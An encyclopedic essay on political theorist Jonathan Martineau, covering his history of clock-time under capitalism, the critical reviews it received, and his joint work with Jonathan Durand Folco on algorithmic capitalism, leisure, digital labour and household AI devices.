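# Jonathan Martineau: political theorist of time, capitalism and technology

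## Training, academic posts and first publications

Jonathan Martineau is a political theorist at the Liberal Arts College of Concordia University in Montreal. His first monograph was a history of clock-time, which is time counted by clocks in equal units, regardless of what happens during each unit. He has since turned to algorithms and artificial intelligence, working mostly with Jonathan Durand Folco, a philosopher at Saint Paul University in Ottawa.

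Martineau's interests in time and technology overlap in the study of work. An employer who pays by the hour needs a unit of time that both sides recognise, and clocks supply one. Software also shapes working hours by assigning tasks and measuring how long they take, and it competes for people's attention after work. Durand Folco and Martineau (2023) argue in *Le capital algorithmique* that algorithms speed up labour time, degrade leisure and tie the hours people spend on care and housework more closely to the market. In his own *Les temporalités sociales et l’expérience du temps à l’ère du capitalisme algorithmique*, Martineau writes about how people experience time under what he and Durand Folco call algorithmic capitalism. His older interest in time has continued alongside his work on AI, and the contents page of *Acadie*, the summer 2025 issue of the left-wing Quebec magazine *À bâbord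 !*, lists his article on sleep time under capitalism.

The move also has a theoretical reason. Durand Folco and Martineau assume that nobody can understand the present wave of technology without understanding recent changes in capitalism, or present-day capitalism without understanding algorithms and AI. On that assumption, a historian of capitalism is well placed to study AI. But a reader who thinks the technology would develop in much the same way under another economic system has no reason to accept the assumption at the outset.

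Readers looking for Martineau's work on AI may come across Joé T. Martineau, a different scholar in the same city. The HEC Montréal profile *Joé T. Martineau* describes a specialist in organisational ethics whose current research includes the ethics and governance of AI.

### A vocabulary from Marx

Much of Martineau's vocabulary comes from Karl Marx. *Capital*, in Marx's sense, is money that its owner invests to get more money back, and then invests again. Marx wrote this circuit as M–C–M′, where M is the money invested, C is the commodities it buys (materials, machines and people's capacity to work), and M′ is the larger sum that returns when the product sells. A loom is therefore capital while it is used in a working mill, but not once it is in a museum.

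*Wage labour* is work that people sell for a set time because they have no other way to live. The employer buys the use of their capacity to work and owns whatever they make in that time. Marx saw this exchange as the source of profit. If the goods a worker needs for one day take four hours to produce and the working day lasts eight, a wage that covers those goods leaves the employer with the product of the other four hours.

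*Value* is what makes different commodities comparable in exchange. Marx measured it by the labour time a society normally needs to produce a thing, however long a particular worker takes. His example was the power loom, which he thought had roughly halved the labour English weavers needed to turn yarn into cloth. Hand weavers kept working at their old pace, but an hour of their work now produced only half as much value as before. The example would interest a theorist of time because a social standard of speed ruins people who have not changed how they work.

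Most economists abandoned labour theories of value in the late nineteenth century and now explain prices by supply and demand. Some Marxists reply that Marx's theory explains why capitalist societies measure wealth in labour time at all, and that predicting prices was not his main aim. Moishe Postone, one of the thinkers in a collection that Martineau edited, read Marx this way. This reading matters for judging Martineau, because an argument about how capitalism organises time can be sound even if the labour theory of value fails to explain prices, provided the argument does not depend on that explanation.

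Martineau opens the first chapter of his book on clock-time, *Time, Capitalism and Alienation* (paperback 2016), with alienation and the related concept of reification. Alienation is the condition in which people's own activity and its products become a power outside their control. Marx chiefly had factory work in mind. Reification is the habit of treating a relation between people as a thing.

*Critical theory* is social theory that explains how domination works in order to help end it. Durand Folco and Martineau place their book in this tradition and say that it rests on a project of emancipation. Such a theory needs evidence for its account of how domination works and separate political and moral arguments for its proposals to end it, so a reader may accept the account but reject the proposals.

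### The doctorate

Martineau took his doctorate in political science at York University in Toronto. The university's record dates his dissertation, *Time, capitalism, and alienation* (Martineau, 2012), to May 2012 and lists David McNally as supervisor. The thesis follows clocks and capitalism from their separate origins to the spread of world standard time, and ends with a discussion of philosophers of time.

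McNally is a Canadian Marxist, as much an activist as a scholar, whose *Against the Market* (1993) deals with the origins of the market and of industrial capitalism. York was a natural place to study such questions because Ellen Meiksins Wood, a historian of political thought who did much to shape the school known as political Marxism, had taught political science there for decades. Political Marxists hold that capitalism began when changes in property relations forced English tenants and landowners to depend on the market and compete in it, and not simply through the growth of trade. Martineau works within that explanation when he describes agrarian capitalism in the English countryside as the transitional phase out of feudalism.

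### *Marxisme anglo-saxon* (2013)

The year after completing the doctorate, Martineau edited *Marxisme anglo-saxon. Figures contemporaines*. The Montreal publisher Lux released it on 7 November 2013, according to Lux Éditeur's rights page, *Jonathan Martineau*. The book runs to more than 400 pages and has a chapter on each of nine thinkers who write in English, including Wood and McNally. Lux presents them as a varied and undogmatic current with some shared leanings, including a distrust of economic reductionism (the view that politics and culture merely follow from the economy) and close attention to the history of relations of domination.

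Durou (2015), a sociologist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, gives the fullest account of the book's contents in *Marxisme anglo-saxon*, a chapter-by-chapter review in *Politique et Sociétés* that shares the book's title. The first part deals with the English New Left. Martineau and Frédérick-Guillaume Dufour write on Perry Anderson and stress his contribution to the *New Left Review*. Xavier Lafrance writes on the historian E. P. Thompson and gives half the chapter to his historical work. Thompson also wrote a famous 1967 essay on clocks and factory discipline, which makes him an obvious predecessor for anyone writing a history of clock-time.

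The second part covers writers who reinterpreted Marx: the geographer David Harvey, Postone, the sociologist Derek Sayer and Simon Clarke. In his major work, which has time in its title, Postone rereads *Capital* together with the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of the 1850s. Martineau wrote the chapter on Clarke, whom Durou associates with Open Marxism. Open Marxists object to structuralist Marxism, which pictures society as a set of levels with the economy at the base. They see money, the state and the market as forms that relations between people take. This approach seems to have stayed with Martineau. A decade later, Durand Folco and Martineau defined algorithmic capital as, among other things, a modality of social relation. They use the term for capital that grows by extracting data and using it in algorithms and AI.

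The last part, on history, theory and practice, covers Robert Brenner, Wood and McNally. The chapter on Brenner goes through the debates that made him known, and Nancy Turgeon's chapter covers Wood's studies of property relations from ancient Greece to the Renaissance. Martineau wrote the closing chapter on McNally, who had supervised his doctorate. Durou's review does not mention this connection. Academic collections often include work by former students, and nothing suggests that the chapter is inaccurate, but it is best read as an introduction by someone close to its subject.

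Martineau therefore edited the book, wrote two of its chapters and co-wrote a third. The book was meant for French speakers, and Durou thinks it filled a real gap. Harvey J. Kaye and Edwin A. Roberts had written surveys of British Marxism in English, but neither had been translated into French, so Durou counts Martineau's book as the first in French on the subject. Durou expects it to be most instructive for Europeans brought up on Louis Althusser, Étienne Balibar and Alain Badiou, the philosophers who dominated Marxist theory in French.

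It is less certain how far the book could reach beyond specialists. Durou praises the depth of research and finds the biographical passages useful, but warns that although the book first appears to be for the general public, it is fairly inaccessible. Students and academics who already know the Marxist canon will follow the debates easily, but newcomers will find the concepts dizzying, and Durou wonders whether an index would have helped them. Durou also regrets the absence of younger writers such as Benno Teschke, Vivek Chibber and Charles Post, and suggests a second volume, while accepting that a book of this length had to stop somewhere. Lux Éditeur lists no foreign rights as sold.

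The collection is part of a wider effort to share ideas between English and French. Lux Éditeur credits Martineau with numerous articles and translations on the history of ideas, particularly social time, but doesn't give the titles of the translations. The academic publisher Brill published his monograph on clock-time in English in 2015, and Lux published a French version, *L'ère du temps*, in 2017.

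### From two universities to one

For some years Martineau taught at two Montreal universities, the English-speaking Concordia and the French-speaking Université du Québec à Montréal. The biography in his July 2016 paperback names both, as does Lux Éditeur's *Jonathan Martineau* (2017), a notice from the end of November, but neither source gives his rank. The notice announced a talk on work and leisure time in globalised markets, which he was to give on 8 December to a critical theory group at McGill University. The later book on AI describes leisure as one of the kinds of time under pressure.

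By February 2024, Martineau was an assistant professor at Concordia's Liberal Arts College, according to the author note to an English summary that he and Durand Folco wrote of their book for a Marxist sociology website. He also signs his solo article on time and algorithms as *professeur adjoint*, the French equivalent. Verso Books' undated author page lists him as an associate professor, the next rank up, so it presumably dates from after the summary. It also names him as director of the Centre for Interdisciplinary Research on Time, Technology and Capitalism (CIRTTC).

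Publishers' descriptions of his field changed over the same period. Lux Éditeur mentions the history of ideas and social time, while Verso Books lists the history of ideas, political economy, critical theory and technology studies. The centre's name also lists technology, between the two subjects of the dissertation. These biographical notes don't mention any degrees before the York doctorate, the year the full-time post began, the courses Martineau teaches, his research grants or the centre's activities.

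### The Liberal Arts College

The college where Martineau works is a small teaching programme within Concordia, a large university. An older description from the university lists a compulsory core of nine courses over three years, worth 42 of the 90 credits needed to graduate. The first six courses are year-long seminars, with two on each of three subject areas: intellectual and political traditions; literature, religion and philosophy; and art and music. Each pair runs from antiquity to the modern period. The final year covers the twentieth century and the relation between science and society, and includes a supervised research essay. The college encourages most students to combine this core with a specialised degree in another department.

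ScholarshipsCanada's more recent listing, *Liberal Arts (BA)*, still describes a small community that studies great works in seminars. The format has therefore lasted, though the exact credits and set texts may have changed.

Concordia University describes the Western tradition, the subject of its great-books programme, as worth studying for its power and beauty, but also for its capacity to criticise itself and correct past exclusions. That may make the programme a more natural home for a Marxist than other great-books programmes, which often treat the classics as a store of permanent wisdom. The seminar on political traditions relates its texts to changing social and historical contexts, and the possible readings include Marx's *Capital* alongside Rousseau and Mary Wollstonecraft. The course on science lists Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which is about how scientific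 communities change their minds.

In the last part of the dissertation, Martineau approaches the history of ideas by relating what Aristotle, Augustine, Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Henri Bergson thought about time to the societies in which they lived. Augustine's *Confessions*, which contains one of the most famous discussions of time in Western philosophy, is also among the books in the college's literature and philosophy seminar. A student there might read it as a meditation on memory and God, while Martineau also treats it as evidence of how people understood time before mechanical clocks.

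## The history of clock time, 2012–2017

Martineau told the history of clock-time first in his York dissertation and then in *Time, Capitalism and Alienation* (2015), which Colette Saint-Hilaire translated into French as *L'ère du temps*. The outline stayed the same. Mechanical clocks appeared in European towns around 1300, in a feudal society that already had merchants and some wage work. Capitalism arose separately and later, in the English countryside. It then made clock-time the dominant way of organising social life, and around 1900 a single system, World Standard Time, was spreading across the globe.

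### Time as a social relation

Martineau starts from the view that time is a social phenomenon. Durou, who also reviewed this book, summarises the idea as social life producing time and time shaping social life in turn. Martineau develops it from the work of two sociologists, Norbert Elias and Barbara Adam. Elias distinguished time from timing, the human activity of relating one series of events to another. Clocks and calendars help people orient themselves, but they depend on timing. A farmer who wants the hay in before the rain is timing without a clock. Adam's term *timescape* covers the many rhythms, tempos and sequences that coexist in a society, some of them ranking above others.

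Martineau thought Elias had left out power. Some people set the hours that others must keep, often because they own the land or the workshop. *Social time relations* is Martineau's term for the ways a society organises time, including who has power over whose time. Within these relations he distinguishes *abstract time*, which is uniform and measurable, from *concrete time*, the particular rhythms of bodies, tasks, communities and nature. An example of concrete time appears in Thompson's *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism*, which cites the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard on the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, for whom the time of day was mainly the order of their tasks with the herd.

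Martineau hopes this approach can resolve an old philosophical problem, the basic conflict Paul Ricœur saw between the time of the universe and time as people experience it. Martineau takes the problem from Ricœur, according to Tomlinson's *Marx, Time, History*, a review essay in *Historical Materialism*. Sociology might overcome the conflict, because a shared way of timing is neither a private feeling nor a fact of nature.

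The book has no counterpart to the dissertation's last part, in which Martineau read philosophers from Aristotle to Bergson in light of their societies. Its contents list has only three chapters, on theory and method, the origins of clock-time and capitalism, and capitalist social time relations. The book still addresses some of the question through Ricœur, who had framed the conflict largely by contrasting Aristotle, who treated time as an aspect of motion, with Augustine, who looked for it in the mind.

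The book also applies the method to Isaac Newton, who in 1687 described an absolute time that flows evenly without relation to anything external. Martineau reads this idea as the theoretical expression of a society that already had an infrastructure of clocks. His reading may help explain why the idea seemed natural in seventeenth-century England, but it doesn't show whether Newton's physics was correct.

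### Clocks before capitalism

The historical argument begins with medieval towns. The French historian Jacques Le Goff had contrasted the time of the Church in these towns with the time of merchants. Towns had bells for many purposes, and Martineau concentrates on the ones that regulated work. Durou explains that he does so because work bells marked how long an activity lasted and set its rhythm, which gave the ruling class a way to control labourers. This early form of time discipline existed before capitalism.

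The reviewers disagree about what Martineau concludes from the bells. Durou says Martineau agrees with Le Goff that merchants' time was already the new dominant time in the Middle Ages. Tomlinson says Martineau criticises Le Goff, and finds the critique particularly strong. In Tomlinson's account, Martineau accepts that clock-time came to dominate medieval work in many respects, but denies that it was hegemonic or that it alienated people from their work. This version fits the rest of the book better. A bell could signal when a weaver should start and stop, but skill and custom still governed the work in between. Martineau also uses the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's idea of *grotesque realism*, a style that celebrates eating, birth, death and renewal, to describe the concrete times of pre-capitalist life.

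Martineau's chronology counts against the popular explanation that clocks were enough to produce modern time discipline. The American critic Lewis Mumford called the clock, rather than the steam engine, the key machine of the industrial age. If clocks were enough, the towns that had them in the fourteenth century should have developed this discipline within a few generations. On Martineau's account they did not, so something else must explain the change. This argument shows that the clock was not a sufficient cause, but leaves open whether it was a necessary one. Martineau still gives clocks a large part, since in his account capitalism took over an existing infrastructure of clock-time.

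Martineau places the clock's invention in feudal society and thinks capitalism explains its later dominance. Carette (2017), in *L'ère du temps*, a review that shares the French edition's title, describes Martineau as arguing that capitalism gave rise to the clock, which would reverse the chronology.

Martineau follows Robert Brenner, whose work he had already included in the 2013 collection, on the origin of capitalism. In Brenner's account, English tenant farmers had to compete for leases and risked losing their land if they could not produce cheaply enough. Farmers cut costs and hired labourers, while people without land had to sell their capacity to work. This process could start without clocks. Martineau describes the labour market as the point where clock-time meets capitalism. Employers now bought labour by time and had to get enough from it to survive in competition. In a passage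 of the book that Durou quotes, Martineau writes that "capitalism universalises clock-time and makes the latter hegemonic".

Durou credits Thompson with the notion of clock-time. Thompson's essay asked how far the new working habits of mature industrial society depended on a change in people's inner sense of time. Martineau shifts the emphasis by beginning earlier, with farming and a market in labour, so in his account the factory extends a change already under way.

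### A yard of cloth

Martineau's account of how clock-time became dominant relies on Marx's theory of value. Marx's power-loom example, adapted here with round numbers, illustrates the theory. If weavers need two hours on average to make a yard of cloth, an average weaver makes five yards in a ten-hour day, which count as ten hours of value. A new loom then cuts the average to one hour. A weaver who keeps the old loom still makes five yards a day, but each yard now counts as one hour, so ten hours of work count as five hours of value. That weaver would have to work twenty hours to produce as much value as before.

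The weaver with the new loom makes ten yards a day, which also count as ten hours. Output has doubled, but the value produced in a day is the same as before. The new loom gives an advantage during the changeover, when the average is still close to two hours a yard and a weaver who needs only one gets credit for nearly two. Others therefore buy the loom, the average falls and the advantage disappears. Everyone must then work at the new standard, although nobody decided to impose it.

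The medieval bell regulated when people worked, but under capitalist time discipline the social average determines how much their work counts for, which puts pressure on every movement during working time. Comparing work with a social average also requires hours of equal length. In Martineau's terms, as Tomlinson reports them, capitalism reduces the concrete times of different kinds of work to abstract time and makes them comparable in units of clock-time.

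Martineau sees two kinds of alienation in this. People sell their time on the market, so someone else controls part of their lives. They also face what Moishe Postone called abstract domination, which comes from a system rather than a particular master. The mill owner in the cloth example is subject to it too, since an owner who ignores the average will eventually go out of business.

Concrete times persist. The weaver with the new loom still gets tired and hungry, and someone still had to raise that weaver from infancy. Postone confined concrete time to the production of material wealth, but Martineau extends it to natural, social and bodily processes in general. He thinks abstract time can subordinate these processes but never fully absorb them, because capitalism depends on them and absorbing them completely would end it. He therefore calls clock-time hegemonic, meaning that it stands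 at the top of a hierarchy in which other times continue to exist.

Martineau's history ends with World Standard Time. Towns once set their clocks by local noon, which comes four minutes later for each degree of longitude west. In 1884, an international conference in Washington recommended Greenwich as the prime meridian, and countries adopted standard zones over the following decades. For Martineau, this gave the hegemony of clock-time an institutional form. Hours in different towns became directly comparable, and noon no longer had to match the sun overhead.

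Standard time is weaker evidence than the cloth example. Any society with railways and telegraphs has a reason to coordinate its clocks, and the Soviet Union kept time zones too. Martineau can reply that he is explaining the power of clock-time under capitalism, not every use of a clock. But then standard time does little to support him unless he also connects it to the way capitalists measure and compare labour.

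### Struggles over time

In his dissertation, Martineau presents capitalist social time relations as a continuing struggle between abstract time and concrete human, social and natural times. If these concrete times survive, people can defend them. According to Tomlinson, the book's two main examples are women's control over pregnancy and childbirth and the resistance of Aboriginal Australians to British colonialism.

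Martineau applies the idea beyond disputes about the length of the working day, to childbirth and colonial Australia. In both cases, controlling time was part of controlling people. The bodily rhythm of childbirth varies from one woman to another, but a hospital imposes a schedule on it by expecting labour to progress by a certain amount each hour. In colonial Australia, missions and employers tried to impose a routine of bells and regular working weeks on people whose movements followed seasons, ceremonies and obligations to kin.

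Time was only part of these conflicts. Aboriginal Australians were also fighting for their land and their lives, and women in childbirth have had to contest medical authority over their bodies. Martineau says he reads such conflicts as temporal struggles, which fairly presents the claim as an interpretation. This reading can bring out something that a history of land or medicine might miss, but it does not show that time was the main thing at stake for the people involved. If every conflict over how to live counts as a struggle over time, the category explains little.

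### Objections and replies

Tomlinson wrote the most demanding review of the book, discussing it together with Stavros Tombazos's *Time in Marx* and Harry Harootunian's *Marx After Marx*. All three writers regard capitalism as an organisation of time. Tomlinson admires the range of Martineau's sources and the questions he raises, but thinks Martineau changes several of Marx's basic categories without saying so. Most importantly, in his view, Martineau treats abstract time, measured by the clock, as identical to Marx's abstract labour-time. Tomlinson argues that, for Marx, money is what makes different kinds of labour equivalent.

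The cloth example supports this objection. A slow weaver learns that two hours now count as one when the cloth sells at market for about half its old price, not by looking at a clock. Tomlinson accepts that abstract labour-time depends on clock-time for its uniform and divisible units, which gives Martineau part of an answer. Martineau can also say that he ranks clock-time above other kinds of time, such as the seasons, and that money belongs in this ranking only if one agrees with Tomlinson that money is a form of time. These replies defend his history of the clock, but they do not answer the complaint that he presents his own theory as Marx's. Tomlinson would not have objected to an open departure from Marx.

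A related objection concerns the phrase "the commodification of time". Tomlinson points out that, in Marx, workers sell their capacity to work, not time itself. Martineau's best defence is that they sell it for a definite period, and that in his own history capitalism and clock-time meet in the labour market. The phrase can therefore serve as shorthand, but it becomes a problem when he calls for the decommodification of time, because it is unclear whether that means shorter hours, less dependence on wages or the end of wage labour.

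Tomlinson also thinks that Martineau relies on Brenner too uncritically, especially in stating that English capitalism developed from within. Marx's own account of capitalism's origins included colonial plunder and slavery as well as the expropriation of English peasants. Martineau can concede some of this without losing his main argument, since clocks would still be older than capitalism even if colonial wealth had helped to create it. The objection is more serious for his account of how clock-time spread. Because that history ends with world time and colonial Australia, he needs to explain what empire contributed from the start.

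Tombazos distinguishes the linear time of production from the cyclical time of circulation, in which goods turn back into money. If cloth takes one week to weave and three weeks to sell, the owner's money is tied up for four weeks, and a faster loom can shorten only the first. Tomlinson also finds that Martineau, by comparison, does not work out how his broad idea of concrete time affects the relation between production and circulation, or between labour-time and free time. Martineau turned to free time soon afterwards, in the McGill lecture that Lux Éditeur announced for December 2017.

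Harootunian is closer to Martineau, as he argues that capitalism takes over older practices without completely remaking them, so that several pasts persist in every present. Tomlinson reads Martineau as likewise denying that capitalism fully absorbs concrete time, and prefers his account to Postone's.

That refusal is also Martineau's best answer to Carette, a retired professor from the Université du Québec à Montréal, who doubts that time is as alienated as Martineau claims. Carette says that employees constantly invent ways to resist, alone or together, openly or in secret, and cites the long fight for shorter hours and overtime pay. The theory can accommodate all this, and Carette accepts that the conclusion softens the argument by imagining that people might recover their concrete times and, with them, control over their history. But ordinary workplace resistance would have tested the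 theory more directly than childbirth or colonial rule. Durou also finds the treatment of resistance too brief and suggests the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Carette still recommends the book to anyone interested in the history of work, despite its long, convoluted sentences and frequent repetition, which Carette blames on the author, not the translator.

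Durou is also surprised that Martineau does not discuss Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist who links alienation to the acceleration of modern life, though Durou does not think the omission weakens the thesis. The cloth example explains why competition forces people to produce more in each hour, but not whether or why life outside work also speeds up. Martineau took up that question in a later article.

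## Research with Jonathan Durand Folco on algorithms, 2020–2023

Martineau wrote that article with Jonathan Durand Folco as part of a joint project on algorithms and capitalism. In their essay *The AI Fix?* (November 2023), they recall starting the project three and a half years earlier, around the spring of 2020.

Durand Folco came to the subject from political philosophy. His *Curriculum vitae* lists a doctorate in philosophy from Université Laval in 2017 and a post at Saint Paul University since 2016. His doctoral research was on participatory democracy in cities, and his book *À nous la ville !* (2017) is a treatise on municipalism, the idea that people can rebuild democracy from city government upwards. He was also writing about technology before the project began. In 2019 he published an article on whether algorithms could speed up the ecological transition. In 2020 he co-wrote a piece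 on digital sobriety and took part in an interview with Hartmut Rosa, the theorist of acceleration whose absence from Martineau's book Durou had regretted.

Martineau brought to the research a knowledge of the history of social time and a close knowledge of Marx. In 2020 he gave a talk at the London conference of the journal *Historical Materialism* on algorithmic capitalism and *social reproduction*, the work of raising, feeding and caring for people, on which paid work depends. Durand Folco published an essay on algorithmic capitalism and American imperialism that September. Both were using the term "algorithmic capitalism" within months of starting the research. They acknowledge that other writers had occasionally used it in English.

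Martineau and Durand Folco gave a lecture together at Collège Édouard-Montpetit, near Montreal, on 31 March 2021. Its title used "surveillance capitalism", a term from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff that they later criticised. That year they also published an article in the Quebec journal *Possibles* that mapped forms of resistance to algorithmic capitalism. In 2023 they published two peer-reviewed articles and the book *Le capital algorithmique*. One of the articles lists the book as forthcoming from Lux under the title *Le capitalisme algorithmique et son monde*, but Écosociété published it, still in the form of twenty theses.

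Martineau and Durand Folco describe the research as shared and do not say who wrote what, so the arguments of 2023 belong to both. The order of their names does not show who contributed what, since Martineau comes first on the two peer-reviewed articles and Durand Folco on the book. Their interests clearly differed, however, in the spring 2024 issue of *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme*, which contains a joint article, *Vers une théorie globale du capitalisme algorithmique* (Martineau and Durand Folco, 2024), and one by each of them alone. Martineau wrote about the experience of time, and Durand Folco wrote about commons and limits on technology in *Dépasser le capitalisme algorithmique par les communs ?* (2024).

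### Why people feel rushed

In *Paradoxe de l’accélération des rythmes de vie et capitalisme contemporain*, Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) try to explain why many people say they are short of time, although on average they work, sleep and rest for about as long as they used to. They report that more than half of Americans surveyed always feel rushed, and that the number has grown almost continuously for decades. Yet a review of studies from fifteen countries found no significant fall in sleep over forty years. Average working hours have been fairly stable, although women now do more paid work and still do most of the housework. Leisure has held steady since 1980 or grown slightly.

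The evidence that people feel more and more rushed is weaker than Martineau and Durand Folco suggest. One of the works they cite, by the time-use researcher John Robinson, covers 1965 to 2010 and is titled *Americans Less Rushed But No Happier*. If the feeling had started to ease by 2010, when smartphones and social media were already spreading, a theory that blames digital technology needs to explain why.

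Their own explanation is that leisure has got worse rather than shorter. They distinguish *discretionary time*, which people control and do not need for basic necessities, from leisure in general, which is any time outside work. A parent who spends two free hours answering messages has as much leisure as one who spends them reading, but less control over it. In one study they cite, interruptions and other tasks broke up as much as half of fathers' discretionary time and 60 per cent of mothers'.

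The joint article takes much of its historical argument from Martineau and cites his 2017 article on culture and acceleration for the history of leisure. Aristotle thought of leisure as time free from economic need, which landowners enjoyed because slaves, labourers and women did the work. Industrial workers later fought for a day of eight hours' work, eight hours' leisure and eight hours' sleep. The clock separated these periods, and women's unpaid housework kept men's leisure free of chores. The joint article extends Martineau's argument about paid working hours to leisure, because companies can now collect data from people and sell their attention to advertisers while they relax.

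App designers use several techniques to lengthen those hours. Drawing on the psychologist Adam Alter, Martineau and Durand Folco describe goals that keep rising, so that someone who walks 12,000 steps today aims for 13,000 tomorrow. Games start easy and become harder, so each new success takes longer. Sounds, lights and "likes" reward people immediately but not entirely predictably. Netflix ends episodes on a cliffhanger and starts the next one automatically, so viewers must act to stop. Notifications interrupt people who have put the screen down, and by one estimate it can take 25 minutes to become fully absorbed in an activity again.

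This is a plausible account of why an evening can feel short, but the evidence for a historical change is thin. The figures on interrupted leisure come from a study published in 2000, before smartphones, so the problem is older than the technology Martineau and Durand Folco blame. They partly accept this when they say that digital capitalism made an existing trend worse. Television already filled much of people's leisure, and broadcasters sold viewers' attention to advertisers. A better test would follow the same people for several years and check whether those who spent more time on screens came to feel more rushed. Martineau and Durand Folco offer their explanation as only part of the answer.

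### The work behind a voice assistant

If companies profit from what people do in their free time, it becomes harder to say what counts as work. In "Les quatre moments du travail algorithmique" (*Anthropologie et Sociétés*, 2023), Martineau and Durand Folco define *algorithmic labour* broadly, as the digital, extractive, industrial and domestic work that sustains algorithmic capital. They discuss Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, mainly in connection with the home, but a speaker that runs Alexa depends on all four kinds of work.

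The extractive work begins in mines. Almost every digital device contains capacitors made with tantalum, a metal from an ore called coltan. According to Martineau and Durand Folco, more than 80 per cent of the world's coltan lies in a region spanning the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. Some people there dig for themselves in small, dangerous mines, while others work at gunpoint for armed groups. Miners often cannot tell coltan from a similar-looking but much less valuable ore, which gives the traders who buy from them an advantage.

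Industrial workers then turn the materials into devices. The article's main example is the Foxconn complex in Shenzhen, which employed more than 430,000 people and made electronics for many brands. Employees worked twelve-hour days, often 72 hours a week, and many lived in company dormitories. The sources for these conditions date from 2010 to 2014 and may not describe the factory today.

The smart speaker depends on digital labour. Well-paid engineers design the software, and people elsewhere do small tasks such as labelling data and correcting transcripts, often for a few cents each. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reported in a 2019 book that median pay on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for such tasks, was below two dollars an hour. Martineau and Durand Folco also count what users do as digital labour. When someone requests a song, Amazon learns what the household likes, gains data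 it can use to sell things, and gets another example for training its speech software.

The Alexa smart speaker is supposed to reduce domestic labour. It can keep a shopping list and reorder soap, but someone has to set it up, correct its mistakes and put the shopping away. That person may also be raising children and cooking for adults who go out to work, which is why Martineau and Durand Folco treat the home as part of the economy.

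It is doubtful that asking for a song is work. Martineau and Durand Folco acknowledge that scholars disagree, but argue that using a platform can usefully count as labour, even when it is fun, because it produces economic value. That test is too broad, since people who stroll down a shopping street make its shops more valuable, but few would say they are working for the landlord. The two articles of 2023 also seem to conflict on this point, because the one on feeling rushed describes the data people leave behind online as a product of attention time, not working time. Counting a written review as work and a data trace as something else could reconcile them, but then asking for a song would not count as work. The question has practical consequences, because Uber drivers and unpaid moderators have fought for recognition as workers.

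In *The AI Fix?*, Martineau and Durand Folco write that data extraction disrupts the old link between labour time and exchange value. This departure from Marx is explicit, unlike those Tomlinson found in the book on clock-time. But the essay does not offer another way to measure value, so it is unclear how much a song request is worth to Amazon, or why.

### Fetishism and automation

Marx used *fetishism* to describe how people mistake the results of human labour for natural properties of commodities. A coat seems to have a price in the same way that it has a weight, although its price depends on relations between people. Martineau and Durand Folco apply the idea to algorithms, while warning that the comparison does not hold in every respect. A user who hears Alexa play a song credits an intelligent machine and overlooks the miners, assemblers and labellers whose work it depends on.

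They call Alexa a double fetish because it hides the labour behind the service and its obedient voice makes users feel in charge while Amazon influences what they buy. The argument usefully corrects the idea that software runs without human labour. But people built power looms too, and the looms still put hand weavers out of business. The fact that people built and trained a system does not show how many of them a company will need once it works.

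This limits what they can conclude about jobs. In 2023 they argued that automation threatens many occupations but does not end work, because it keeps creating new tasks for people. The book adds that automation makes work more precarious. Their evidence includes the constant demand for people to train and check AI systems and the rise of gig work without a fixed wage or job security. This evidence shows that new and often bad jobs appeared alongside the technology. To show that work overall will persist, they would need to compare the number of new tasks with the number that disappear. They wrote before AI agents could carry out long software projects with little supervision, so the labelling jobs of that period are a poor guide to how much human work such systems need now.

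### Care and housework

*The AI Fix?* returns to the subject of Martineau's 2020 talk. It appeared in *Spectre*, a Marxist journal, although the catalogue of Obvia, a Quebec research network on AI and society, wrongly lists it under the magazine *Phenomenal World*. The essay is on *Spectre*'s website with the same date as in the catalogue, and Durand Folco's CV also places it in *Spectre*. A later article in the journal, *Toward AI Realism*, cites it as pages 22 to 41 of issue 8.

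The essay builds on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who describes capitalism as an *institutionalized social order*, meaning an economy together with the politics, care work and nature it relies on. Employers need workers who have eaten, slept and grown up in someone's care, but they do not pay the full cost of any of this. If they demand longer hours and lower wages, families have less time and money for care, and the economy damages the care it needs. Martineau and Durand Folco think Fraser leaves out technology, although no form of capitalism could have worked without tools, transport and communication.

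Martineau and Durand Folco see two changes in the home. First, families buy more of the care and housework they once did themselves. This began well before AI, when households in rich countries hired migrant domestic workers, and platforms such as Care.com now organise some of that market. The second, newer change is that household devices collect data from the people who use them, so a company can keep profiting from a fridge or a bed after selling it. Samsung's smart fridge has cameras inside and takes grocery orders, and the Sleep Number bed records its owner's heartbeat, breathing and movements. They argue that this brings family life into the accumulation of capital in a way that washing machines did not.

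They doubt that such devices will save much time. The American feminist Betty Friedan observed in the 1960s that housework expanded to fill the hours available, even as appliances improved. A smart fridge may likewise save a trip to check the milk but add the chore of programming the fridge. Most of the essay's evidence describes what products can do and how companies sell them. It shows that the devices can collect intimate data but does not measure how many hours of housework they add or remove. Martineau and Durand Folco acknowledge that an assistant might lighten some tasks while reducing users' privacy.

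Some of that work is emotional. Housewives and domestic workers have long had to absorb other people's bad moods, and many users now shout at Alexa. Martineau and Durand Folco suggest that the people who do the housework may get some relief if the machine takes some of the abuse. But they lean towards the more pessimistic possibility that a household used to shouting at a female-sounding assistant will come to think it normal to treat domestic workers that way.

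Their best evidence is about care robots, which people have tried in practice. James Wright, who studied elder care in Japan, found that the robots created maintenance work, reduced the skill involved in caring and cost a great deal. Some residents refused to follow a robot's instructions unless a human was there too. Martineau and Durand Folco still see a use for a device that detects falls. They object to replacing carers, especially where companies also want to collect data and cut costs.

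### A new stage of capitalism

In *Le capital algorithmique*, Martineau and Durand Folco bring these studies together under a central thesis that capitalism entered a new stage after the financial crisis of 2007–08. During the 2000s, companies had learned to collect huge amounts of data and use them to predict behaviour. The crisis then weakened the older, finance-led model. Central banks made borrowing cheap, investors looked for better returns in technology, and machine learning gave companies new uses for the data. Martineau and Durand Folco see the slow recovery of the 2010s as a transition between the two stages.

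They distinguish algorithmic capital from *algorithmic capitalism*, their name for the whole society around it. To explain what makes a stage, they borrow from regulation theory, a school of economics that studies how institutions keep capitalism stable for a time. Each stage combines a regular way of accumulating capital with rules and habits that support it. Under Fordism, for example, mass production was combined with wages high enough for workers to buy the goods. In the new stage, data extraction drives accumulation, and algorithms help keep people's behaviour in line with it.

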